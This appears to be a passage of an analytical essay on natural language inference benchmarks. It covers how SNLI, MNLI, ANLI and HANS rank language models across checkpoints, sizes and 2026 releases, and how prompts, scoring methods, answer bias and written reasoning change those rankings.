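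It is odd that an 8B model stayed at chance on SNLI when Vania and colleagues' million-word RoBERTa models reached about 79%. Those models, however, were fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, and the 8B model was not. The 8B model may well have been better at English than they were but unable to apply that ability to choosing among three lettered options called entailment, neutral and contradiction. Its score rose fairly steadily on alphaNLI, which uses no technical labels, and this fits the explanation.

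To put a number on how steadily, the researchers used a measure called monotonicity from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), an earlier paper also led by Madaan. It is the Kendall rank correlation between the scores of successive checkpoints and a list that only goes up. We take every possible pair of checkpoints and count how often the later one scored higher:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

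If five checkpoints score 40%, 45%, 43%, 50% and 55%, only one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order (the second and third checkpoints), so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. τ is 1 if the score rises every time and about 0 if it varies at random.

They computed this for both accuracy and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right letter. Negative log-likelihood should fall as the model improves, so they compared it with a decreasing list. This measure can show progress that accuracy misses, for example when the probability of the right letter rises from 10% to 30% but another letter is still more probable.

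| Set | 8B, accuracy | 8B, log-likelihood | 70B, accuracy | 70B, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| MNLI | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HANS | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| ANLI round 3 | not given | not given | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| alphaNLI | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.05 means that the later of two checkpoints scored higher in 52.5% of pairs, which is barely better than chance. A τ of 0.64 means that it scored higher in 82% of pairs.

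The low τ values for the 8B model are mostly another floor effect. If a model guesses throughout training, its accuracy stays flat apart from noise, and τ is near zero however good the test is. Log-likelihood gives a slightly higher τ on the three sets where the model was at chance, so the model was learning something that accuracy didn't show. For the 70B model, accuracy put between 10% and 22% of checkpoint pairs in the wrong order. Many of those pairs are presumably neighbouring checkpoints with almost the same true ability.

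In the published abstract, Madaan and colleagues conclude that NLI tasks "discriminate well between models at various stages of training". The 70B run and the early gap between the two sizes support this, but the 8B run doesn't. On most of the sets, the 8B model's accuracy didn't show whether the last 100 billion tokens of training had helped. In the body of the paper, they are more cautious and warn that the sets may not suit closely spaced checkpoints at this scale.

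There is also only one training run per size. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* measured how much final scores varied across ten runs that differed only in their random starting point. A single run can't show how much of a curve's fluctuation would recur if the run were repeated. This hardly affects the comparison between a model at chance and one that beats BERT, but it means the difference between a τ of 0.57 on HANS and 0.64 on SNLI shouldn't be given much weight.

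### An inversion in the Phi-3 family

Madaan and colleagues missed one release paper that reports scores on an NLI set, Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (April 2024). It gives ANLI scores for three small models in the same family, with seven solved examples in the prompt. The table below adds their scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and Microsoft's average over 19 tests, including ANLI and MMLU.

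| Model | Parameters | ANLI | MMLU | Average of 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 52.8% | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 58.1% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 55.8% | 78.0% | 78.5% |

On ANLI, the middle model scores 2.3 points higher than the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. On the other 18 tests Microsoft used, the largest model scores higher on 16, ties on one, and scores 0.6 points lower on one, so ANLI ranks the two models in the opposite order from nearly all of them.

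Whether the inversion is more than noise depends on how many items Microsoft used, and the results table doesn't list the number or the round. If Microsoft used only round 3, which has 1,200 items, the gap is about 28 items. Two models with scores like these typically have about 290 items on which exactly one of them is right, so McNemar's test gives 28² / 290 = 2.7, short of the 3.84 needed for significance. If Microsoft pooled all three rounds, there are 3,200 items and the gap is about 74. At the same rate of disagreement, exactly one model is right on about 780 items, and the test gives 74² / 780 = 7.0, which is significant.

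Even the second result would be somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because searching 19 tests for a reversal and then checking that one for significance produces "significant" reversals too often. The three models are also a less uniform family than the Llamas. Phi-3-medium has the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as Phi-3-mini, but Phi-3-small has a different tokenizer, a different attention design and some extra multilingual training data. Microsoft notes that scores on several tests improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion, and suggests that the training data may not have suited the largest model.

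The cleaner comparison is therefore between mini and medium. Medium has nearly four times as many parameters, but it scores only 3.0 points higher on ANLI, compared with 9.2 points higher on MMLU. With 1,200 items, a three-point gap would be only about two standard errors, even after pairing. The ANLI scores put the two models in the right order, but they are much weaker evidence for that order than the MMLU scores.

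Microsoft ran six other models through the same prompts. Mistral 7B got 47.1% on ANLI and Mixtral 8x7B got 55.2%, the same order that Madaan and colleagues found with different prompts. The three weakest models on MMLU were also the three weakest on ANLI: Microsoft's older Phi-2 (42.5%), Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemma 7B (48.7%). The remaining six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (58.1%), fall within 5.3 points of one another on ANLI but span 11.5 points on MMLU.

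Within that group, the models rank differently on MMLU and ANLI. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the lowest MMLU score of the six, 66.5%, but comes third on ANLI with 57.3%, ahead of Phi-3-medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Microsoft filtered the Phi-3 training text for educational value, which probably helps more with MMLU's exam questions than with ANLI's task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

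## Do they separate the models of 2026?

The newest models that Madaan and colleagues tested came out in 2024. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran eight language models on MNLI and ANLI, mainly to see how well they perform on sentences with words deleted. Their baseline scores on the unaltered sentences are the best public evidence of how recent models do on the two sets.

Four of the eight models have public weights: Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The others run on company servers: OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok 4.7. All eight received the same instruction with no solved examples. Seven answered directly, with reasoning switched off, but Grok 4.7 reasoned first because it can't run without reasoning.

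On MNLI, the models with public weights answered all 9,815 items in the matched development section, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral answered a sample of 2,000 and Grok 4.7 answered the first 400. The ANLI score is the average of the three test rounds, which have 3,200 items in total. Grok 4.7 answered 400 items per task, or 1,200 in all if each round counts as a task, as it seems to elsewhere in the paper.

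| System | MNLI items | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 400 | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9,815 | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2,000 | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2,000 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 9,815 | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 9,815 | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9,815 | 88.8% | 51.4% |
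| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, for reference | 9,815 | 87.8% | 56.1% |

### Two sizes of OLMo

The two OLMo models are the cleanest comparison because they were trained on the same data and one has more than four times as many parameters. Their scores differ by only half a point on MNLI, where the smallest reliably detectable gap is 0.9 points with 9,815 items, but by 10.2 points on ANLI, about four times the detectable gap there.

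The larger OLMo sometimes has a small advantage on MNLI, depending on the prompt and the scoring method. Subtracting each label's average score removes any constant preference for one answer, and the 32B model then leads by 90.8% to 88.3%, well outside the noise. With five solved examples in the prompt and a sample of 2,000 items, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with that many items.

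On ANLI, the gap between these two models is similar however it is measured. It is 10.4 points after the correction and 11.0 with five examples. It is 11.0 points in each of the first two rounds and 9.3 in the third, so any single round would have been enough to rank them.

### MNLI and ANLI rank the eight models differently

A user who chose a model by its MNLI score would pick OLMo 3 32B, with Qwen3.8-27B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo just behind it in a statistical tie. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo scores 7 points higher than GPT-4o, 15 higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17 higher than Grok 4.7. Sampling error can't explain these gaps, since the standard error is only about 2.2 points even for Grok 4.7, which has just 400 items. A fine-tuned version of the smaller RoBERTa, a 2019 design, also beats five of the eight models.

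On ANLI, the same 7-billion-parameter model comes last and Grok 4.7 comes first, though Grok's lead over Qwen is only 2.7 points and could be luck. The eight models form 28 pairs, and the two sets put 15 in the same order and 13 in opposite orders. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.05.

Eight models are far too few to estimate the correlation between MNLI and ANLI precisely. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.7, and dropping Grok 4.7 alone raises the correlation to 0.36. Still, two tests of the same task should agree strongly if both measure ability. Qian and colleagues compared the rankings from related benchmarks using Kendall's correlation and found an average agreement of at least 0.52 for each of their 15 tests. The same statistic for MNLI and ANLI here is 0.07.

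Their discriminability score, which rises with the spread of the scores relative to their average, can also be worked out from the table.

| | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80.3 | 64.3 |
| Standard deviation | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 24 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Discriminability score | 0.09 | 0.14 |

These figures rest on only eight models, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not compute them. Both scores fall below the lower threshold of 0.2 set by Qian and colleagues, whose 15 tests had a lowest score of 0.11, for a set of school science questions. But their smallest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which widens the range, and a three-label test can't reach a high value on this formula.

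The low values are also somewhat misleading about what is wrong. A standard deviation of eight or nine points is large enough for tests of this size, and most of the pairs differ by more than the noise. But much of the spread on MNLI has little to do with ability. For example, Muse Glimmer scores 67.2% partly because it strongly favours one answer. Without differences of that kind, the strong performers cluster at 89%.

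### Does ANLI agree with a general index?

ANLI's ranking of the models looks more sensible, but checking it requires an outside measure of ability. One candidate is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through a range of tests and combines the results into one score. The comparison here covers four of the eight models.

Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August, one point behind that month's version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). The nearest figure for Grok 4.7 is Grok 4.5's score of 54 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Grok 4.7 is a later version and presumably no worse.

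According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best proprietary model of spring 2025 scored 35. GPT-4o had been on sale for about a year by then, so it can't have scored more than 35.

The table adds accuracy on RTE, the older two-label set, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also ran. Its development section has just 277 items.

| System | General index | ANLI | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 54 (for Grok 4.5) | 77.9% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
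| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 57.7% | 74.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | 75.2% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35 or less | 71.4% | 81.5% | 80.1% |

Three of these models score about the same on the index, and GPT-4o scores far lower. On MNLI, however, GPT-4o scores higher than two of the three. On ANLI it scores higher than only one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by 13.7 points, more than ten standard errors. DeepSeek also scores 17.5 points below Qwen on ANLI, although the two are one point apart on the index. So ANLI also misorders the models, though less often than MNLI.

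The index figures come from models reasoning at length, but the NLI scores of DeepSeek and Qwen come from runs with reasoning off. This difference matters a little, because Artificial Analysis found that two other open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, scored 7 and 5 points lower on the index without reasoning. A similar loss would still leave DeepSeek and Qwen about ten points above GPT-4o's upper limit.

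It also doesn't seem to explain why DeepSeek did so much worse than Qwen. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 10,938 questions from 36 datasets, each with a fixed set of possible answers. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got 73.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lighter model in DeepSeek's range, got 72.8%. If the lighter DeepSeek can nearly match Qwen on a broad test, the heavier one's 17-point deficit on ANLI probably has to do with this particular prompt and set of labels.

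The RTE scores support this. On RTE, a model only has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and DeepSeek and Grok both score within three points of Qwen. Both models can evidently recognise entailment, so much of what they lose on MNLI may come from choosing between neutral and contradiction.

RTE is also the only one of the three sets on which GPT-4o ranks last of the four, as expected from the index. I think this is weak evidence, since it rests on 277 items and four models.

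### Other recent scores

ANLI still clearly separates larger models from smaller ones within a family. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on ANLI's third round. It reports macro-F1, which averages a score for each label and is usually close to accuracy on a balanced set. The last column gives each model's best result over many choices of solved examples, which inflates every model's score.

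| Family | Model | No examples | Best with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Phi-4 | full size | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |

Without examples, the larger model in every family leads the smaller one by 13.5 to 16 points. But the three large models are within 1.5 points of one another, and so are the three small ones. Adding examples moves Gemma 3 27B from last to first among the large models. The round separates large models from small ones but doesn't reliably rank models of similar size.

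The scores without examples are all multiples of half a point, as they would be if accuracy were measured on 200 items. If Perez and colleagues did use only 200 items, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That error would be small enough to tell model sizes apart but too large to rank models within a size class.

MNLI still produces a wide range of scores among small models. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, a 2026 study of prompting with solved examples, reports 50.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, 75.0% for a Mistral model, 80.7% for Phi 4 Mini and 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Phi 4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, about matches Gemma, which is more than twice its size, and beats the slightly smaller Llama by 30 points. Mistral Large 3 also scored 80.7% in the November comparison, with a different prompt. The floor effect remains for the smallest models, as the untuned 0.8-billion-parameter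 model that Boufouss and colleagues started from scored at chance on both SNLI (34.3%) and ANLI (about 33.5%).

Top accuracy on MNLI-style items seems to level off at about 91%. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that developers had fine-tuned to choose among fixed options, most of them built on Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3.8 27B. The models averaged 91.2% on a sample of at most 100 English items from XNLI, a multilingual set modelled on MNLI. RoBERTa had reached 90.8% on MNLI itself in 2019. The items differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but seven years of better base models have raised accuracy very little here.

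SNLI has few recent scores. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a fine-tuned RoBERTa on 561 SNLI items, about half chosen because the hypothesis alone doesn't give away the label. GPT-4o scored higher than RoBERTa on that harder half (85.6% to 83.1%) and lower on the rest (96.3% to 98.9%). Overall, each model got about 510 items right.

Reasoning narrows the differences on SNLI still further. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, recorded the answers of seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to the ChaosNLI items before and after each model reasoned.

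| Set | Range of seven models before reasoning | Range after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI subset | 54.5% to 76.6% | 75.0% to 77.8% |
| MNLI subset | 43.7% to 73.4% | 60.9% to 68.9% |
| alphaNLI | 74.9% to 86.8% | 86.0% to 89.0% |

With reasoning, the seven models score within 2.8 points of each other on SNLI. Seven equally good models would spread out nearly that far by chance on 1,514 items. On MNLI, reasoning lowered the scores of five models, in one case by nine points. Grok 4.7's poor MNLI score may have a similar cause, though one model tested on 400 items is too little evidence to tell.

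### The strongest systems are missing

No one appears to have published SNLI, MNLI or ANLI scores for the strongest models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models and the current Claude and Gemini models. Researchers who still work on NLI tend to use older models for comparison. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (April 2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo as its hosted baselines, and GPT-4o is the only OpenAI model in the November comparison.

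The closest substitute is Duan and colleagues' 36-dataset test, which includes two GPT-6 models. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Luna scored 80.9% and GPT-6 Sol 79.9%. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6, Sol scored eight points higher than Luna on the general index. If Sol is still the stronger model, even a broad test of nearly 11,000 questions ranked the two in the wrong order without reasoning. ANLI has less than a third as many questions, all of one type, so it might well do no better.

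Grok 4.7's 77.9% suggests that a strong reasoning model could still improve somewhat on ANLI, but how much depends on how many of the items it got wrong have a defensible label. Finding out would not be expensive, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis paid 126 dollars for all their queries to hosted models, including those used to write their new test items.

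## How much do the prompt and the scoring method change the result?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a single prompt per task and warn that another prompt could give different absolute scores. Changing the prompt can affect a score more than moving from a small model to a large one. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models on a balanced selection of 3,000 MNLI items with four kinds of prompt. Mistral 7B scored 49.4% when it had to answer at once and 69.6% when told to reason step by step first, a gain of 20.2 points. With the plain prompt, Llama 2 70B beat Llama 2 7B by 15.6 points.

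### Getting an answer out of a model

Researchers have four common ways to find out which label a prompted model would choose for a pair such as "Maria caught the last train home after the concert" and "Maria enjoyed the concert", whose correct label is neutral.

Madaan and colleagues take the most probable answer letter as the model's answer. If a model gives 5% to A (entailment), 12% to B (neutral) and 3% to C (contradiction), its answer is neutral, even though it would most likely have written something else. This method always produces an answer, but the model has to connect each letter with its label, and it may favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of the sentences. Chen and colleagues vary the order of the options to reduce this bias.

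For the four models with public weights, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead compare the probabilities of the words "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The model no longer has to match letters to labels, but "neutral" is a much more common word than "entailment", and a model may favour it for that reason alone.

Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers let the model write its answer and have a program look for the label. The program can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Pall scored the twelve models' answers on financial regulation twice, once by matching text and once by asking another model to judge them. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero. One DeepSeek model came last by text matching, but the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that the matching had rejected. An NLI answer is one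 of three words, so text matching should make far fewer mistakes there.

A model that writes freely can also reason without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On a set of logic and language tasks, 32% of the answers still ran past 16 tokens, and about 44% of those long answers contained a step of reasoning. None of the tests was an NLI set, so these percentages may not hold for MNLI. Scoring by letter or by word prevents this problem because the model doesn't write anything.

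In the fourth method, Yuan's team ask the model for a step-by-step analysis followed by a line with the answer, and read the label from that line. Grok 4.7 also reasoned before answering, though its prompt didn't ask it to.

### Solved examples

Madaan and colleagues found that all six models they tested did poorly on every set except alphaNLI when the prompt contained no solved examples. A single example improved the scores greatly. More than three or four added little, and the gains levelled off at about ten. They drew the examples at random once and kept them fixed, so their curves don't show how much the scores depend on which examples are chosen.

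I suspect much of the gain from adding an example occurs because the prompt without examples doesn't contain a question, rather than because the models learn the task from the example. That prompt shows two sentences, three options and the word "Answer:", so a base model has to guess what the options are for. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's prompt includes the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" With that prompt, two base models, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, got about 89% on MNLI with no examples, and adding five examples didn't improve their scores. The OLMo models are also newer than the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues tested, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

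On ANLI, by contrast, five examples in the prompt raised the average over the three rounds by 2.2 points for the smaller OLMo and 2.8 for the larger one, perhaps because ANLI's labels are harder to guess from a description.

Examples in the prompt may not help if they come from a different dataset. On a small NLI set built around particular phrasal constructions, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports 74% for Llama 3 70B without examples, 75% with one example from SNLI and 84% with one from the set itself. Both examples show the model what an answer looks like, but only the second shows how the set's creators use the labels.

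Adding examples to the prompt has mixed effects on chat models. In Yuan's test, three examples raised Mistral 7B by 14.5 points and GPT-3.5 by 5.0, but lowered GPT-4 by 1.7 and ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, by 4.4. Whether examples help or hurt can also depend on the scoring. On school mathematics, Ariel and colleagues found that five examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average when the length of the output was unrestricted, and raised it by 2.9 when models had to stop after a few words. The examples gave answers without reasoning, and models that saw them nearly stopped reasoning without being asked to.

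### GPT-4o at 81.5% and at 91%

In the November 2026 comparison, GPT-4o scored 81.5% on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 91% for GPT-4o on the same development section. Using that figure in the November table would move GPT-4o from fourth place to first.

The two prompts set different tasks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ask for one of three words, on a sample of 2,000 items. Min and colleagues ask for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise. "No" is correct for both neutral and contradiction items, so confusing those two labels doesn't lower a model's score.

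Merging neutral and contradiction into one label could account for the whole gap between GPT-4o's 81.5% in the three-label test and its 91% in the two-label test. It would score 91% with two labels if 9.5 of the 18.5 points it lost in the three-label test came from confusing neutral with contradiction. The baselines also differ. A model that always gave the same label would be right on about one third of the items in the three-label test, while one that always answered "No" would be right on about two thirds in the two-label test. GPT-4o covers 72% of the distance from baseline to a perfect score in the three-label test and 73% in the two-label test.

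Min and colleagues give chance on MNLI as 33%, the figure for three labels, but their test much more likely used two, because a model that answers only "Yes" or "No" can't label neutral items and contradictions differently. In their test, five solved examples lowered the score from 91% to 89%.

### Answer bias

Yuan and colleagues tested models on MNLI items balanced among the three labels. GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2 chose neutral too often, while ChatGLM3-6B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 leaned towards entailment. This answer bias, a preference for one label whatever the input, lowers accuracy even if the model can tell the three relations apart quite well.

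Centred accuracy corrects for it. The researcher averages the model's score for each label over all the items, subtracts that average from the label's score on each item, and picks the label with the highest adjusted score. Here are invented scores for three items, where a higher number means the model gives the word a higher probability.

| Correct label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Raw answer | Centred scores | Centred answer |
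|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 5 | 6 | 1 | Neutral | 2, −1, −2 | Entailment |
| Neutral | 2 | 8 | 2 | Neutral | −1, 1, −1 | Neutral |
| Contradiction | 2 | 7 | 6 | Neutral | −1, 0, 3 | Contradiction |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 3 | | | |

The raw answers are all neutral, so the model gets one item out of three right. After centring, it gets all three right. The scores contained the information needed, but a constant preference for "neutral" hid it.

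The correction doesn't use the correct labels, but it does assume that the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the items were neutral, a high average score for "neutral" would be justified, and subtracting it would make the predictions worse. The correction also needs the model's scores for each label, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis couldn't get for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7.

Muse Glimmer 30B scored 67.2% on MNLI and gave the same answer to 63% of the items. Its centred score on the unaltered sentences is about 82% by our estimate, so answer bias accounts for about 15 points of its deficit. We calculated the centred score from the test with the nouns deleted, in which the model lost 25.7 centred points and kept 47% of its margin above chance. The lost points are therefore 53% of the margin, which puts the full margin at about 48.5 points above the chance score of 33.3%. The same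 calculation gives the published centred scores of both OLMo models to within a point.

For the OLMo pair the correction is small, but it changes the verdict.

| Procedure on MNLI | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, raw accuracy | 88.8% | 89.3% | 0.5 |
| No examples, centred accuracy | 88.3% | 90.8% | 2.5 |
| Five examples, centred accuracy, 2,000 items | 88.4% | 89.0% | 0.6 |

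Only the gap in the middle row is large enough to detect reliably, so MNLI separates the two models under that procedure but not under the other two. On ANLI, the larger model is well ahead under all three. When a gap is as small as the one on MNLI, a researcher can make it appear or disappear by changing only the procedure.

Raw accuracy is the figure to report for someone who plans to use the model with exactly this prompt, since that is the accuracy they will get. Centred accuracy is more useful for judging whether the model can distinguish the three relations.

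### Written reasoning

The table shows the MNLI accuracies that Yuan and colleagues measured in 2024. The models are old, but few studies have tested so many on the same dataset with several prompts.

| Model | Plain | Three examples | Reasoning | Reasoning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2% | 77.9% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 70.9% |
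| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 59.1% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 63.9% | 69.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 40.2% | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0% | 35.6% | 48.9% | 40.0% |

GPT-4 ranks first and Gemini Pro second with every prompt, so MNLI could still be used to identify the two best models. The ranking is much less stable in the middle of the table, where Llama 2 70B leads Mistral 7B by 8.3 points with the plain prompt, trails it by 9.3 with reasoning, and leads again by 3.3 with reasoning and examples.

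Reasoning helped the six weaker models and lowered the scores of the two strongest, which narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 45.6 points to 33.3. But GPT-4's fall from 85.6% to 81.3% may be partly chance. All four scores for the GPT models with reasoning are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be on 300 items. If Yuan's team used only 300 items for the costlier runs, the fall is less than two standard errors. Two newer models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, gained 3.1 and 4.5 points from reasoning.

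Reasoning similarly narrowed the range of scores among Chen and colleagues' seven models on SNLI. On MNLI the scores stayed further apart, but the models ranked in a different order.

| Model | MNLI subset before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% | 67.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 67.0% | 64.0% |
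| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 61.4% | 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.7% | 67.2% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moves from last place to joint second, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS moves from second to sixth. People often disagree on these items, so the full development section would probably show smaller changes.

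Chen's team also had one model choose the label after reading another model's reasoning. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, and the model that read it for almost none. They then cut each text into ten parts and fed them in one at a time. After seven parts the text accounted for 18% of the variation, and after nine for 65%. They suggest this is because such texts usually end by stating a conclusion, which the second model adopts. Accuracy after reasoning thus measures how well a model reasons its way to a label, while a score from probabilities alone measures its immediate judgment, so the two may rank models differently.

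Reasoning may hurt on MNLI because it makes models too strict. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" more literally. Most people who hear that some of the guests left assume that not all of them did, so they would label "Not all of the guests left" an entailment, while a logician would label it neutral. MNLI's labels come from ordinary readers, so a model that interprets sentences as a logician would will lose points. This explanation fits the MNLI losses, but the experiment on "some" and "or" didn't test it on MNLI.

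There is less evidence for ANLI. Grok 4.7 ranked first, but without a version of Grok that answers directly, we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so the same problem is spreading to other systems.

### When two published scores are comparable

Two NLI scores are comparable if both tests used the same number of labels and either the same items or samples of the same section large enough to detect the gap in question. GPT-4o's two MNLI scores almost certainly come from tests with different numbers of labels. The prompt, the number and source of the solved examples, and the method of reading the answer should also match, including whether the model could reason first and whether the researcher centred the scores.

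By these standards, the two OLMo models' MNLI scores are comparable. GPT-4o's 81.5% is less comparable with OLMo's 89% because GPT-4o answered only a sample of the items. Grok 4.7's 71.8% comes from an entirely different procedure, run on 400 items.

Even a perfectly matched comparison may hold for only one prompt, so a careful study would repeat it with a second. Ariel and colleagues ranked models by how much reasoning helped them. Changing the template at random kept the order of 92% to 96% of model pairs, while switching between free and cut-off answers reversed about a fifth. If this carries over to NLI, whether a model has room to reason matters more than the exact wording of the prompt.

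A paired test can detect smaller gaps between models, but it requires each model's answer to each item, which published accuracies don't provide. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* follows the better practice of making all its comparisons on fixed sets of items with McNemar's test. For the 30 comparisons among fine-tuned models, it lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017, because with that many comparisons some differences could appear significant by chance.

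## What does HANS reveal about large language models?

A consistent preference for one label lowers a model's accuracy somewhat on MNLI, but it can determine the entire score on HANS. A model that always answers "entailment" gets every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

This happened with ChatGLM3-6B when Yuan and colleagues put three solved MNLI examples in the prompt. The model scored 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the non-entailed ones for all three heuristics.

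Overall accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between how often the model answers "entailment" on entailed pairs and how often it does so on non-entailed pairs. A model that answers "entailment" on 80% of entailed pairs and 30% of non-entailed pairs scores 50 + (80 − 30)/2 = 75%. A constant preference for one answer therefore can't by itself raise accuracy above 50%, but it can lower the score of a model that can distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

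We can also calculate a model's accuracy on each half of HANS from its overall accuracy if we know how often it answers "entailment". The versions of BERT that Min and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" 94.7% of the time, so their accuracy was about 97% on the entailed half and 7% on the other.

The original BERT results from 2019 showed the same pattern. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on entailed pairs, depending on the heuristic, but on non-entailed pairs it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. Crowd workers also made many mistakes on HANS, but their accuracy was similar on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

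### Thirty templates, not 30,000 questions

The paper lists thirty templates, some of which have several versions. For example, the phrase "near the judge" may attach to the subject or the object. For their test on people, McCoy and colleagues split the templates further by version and key word ("believed", "thought", "assumed"), which gave 114 categories. Even so, the non-entailed examples for each heuristic come from only five templates.

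The five non-entailed constituent templates show how much this matters. SPINN is an older network that reads a sentence through its grammatical tree.

| Premise | Hypothesis | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 29% | 50% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 2% | 0% |
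| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 1% | 22% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 20% | 1% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 0% | 8% |
| Average | | 10% | 16% |

BERT leads by about six points. If the 5,000 items were independent, that would be more than eight standard errors. But BERT is ahead on three templates and behind on two, and if we treat the five differences as the data, the standard error is 7.6 points, which is larger than the lead. BERT does better on these particular sentences, but that is weak evidence that it handles embedded clauses better in general.

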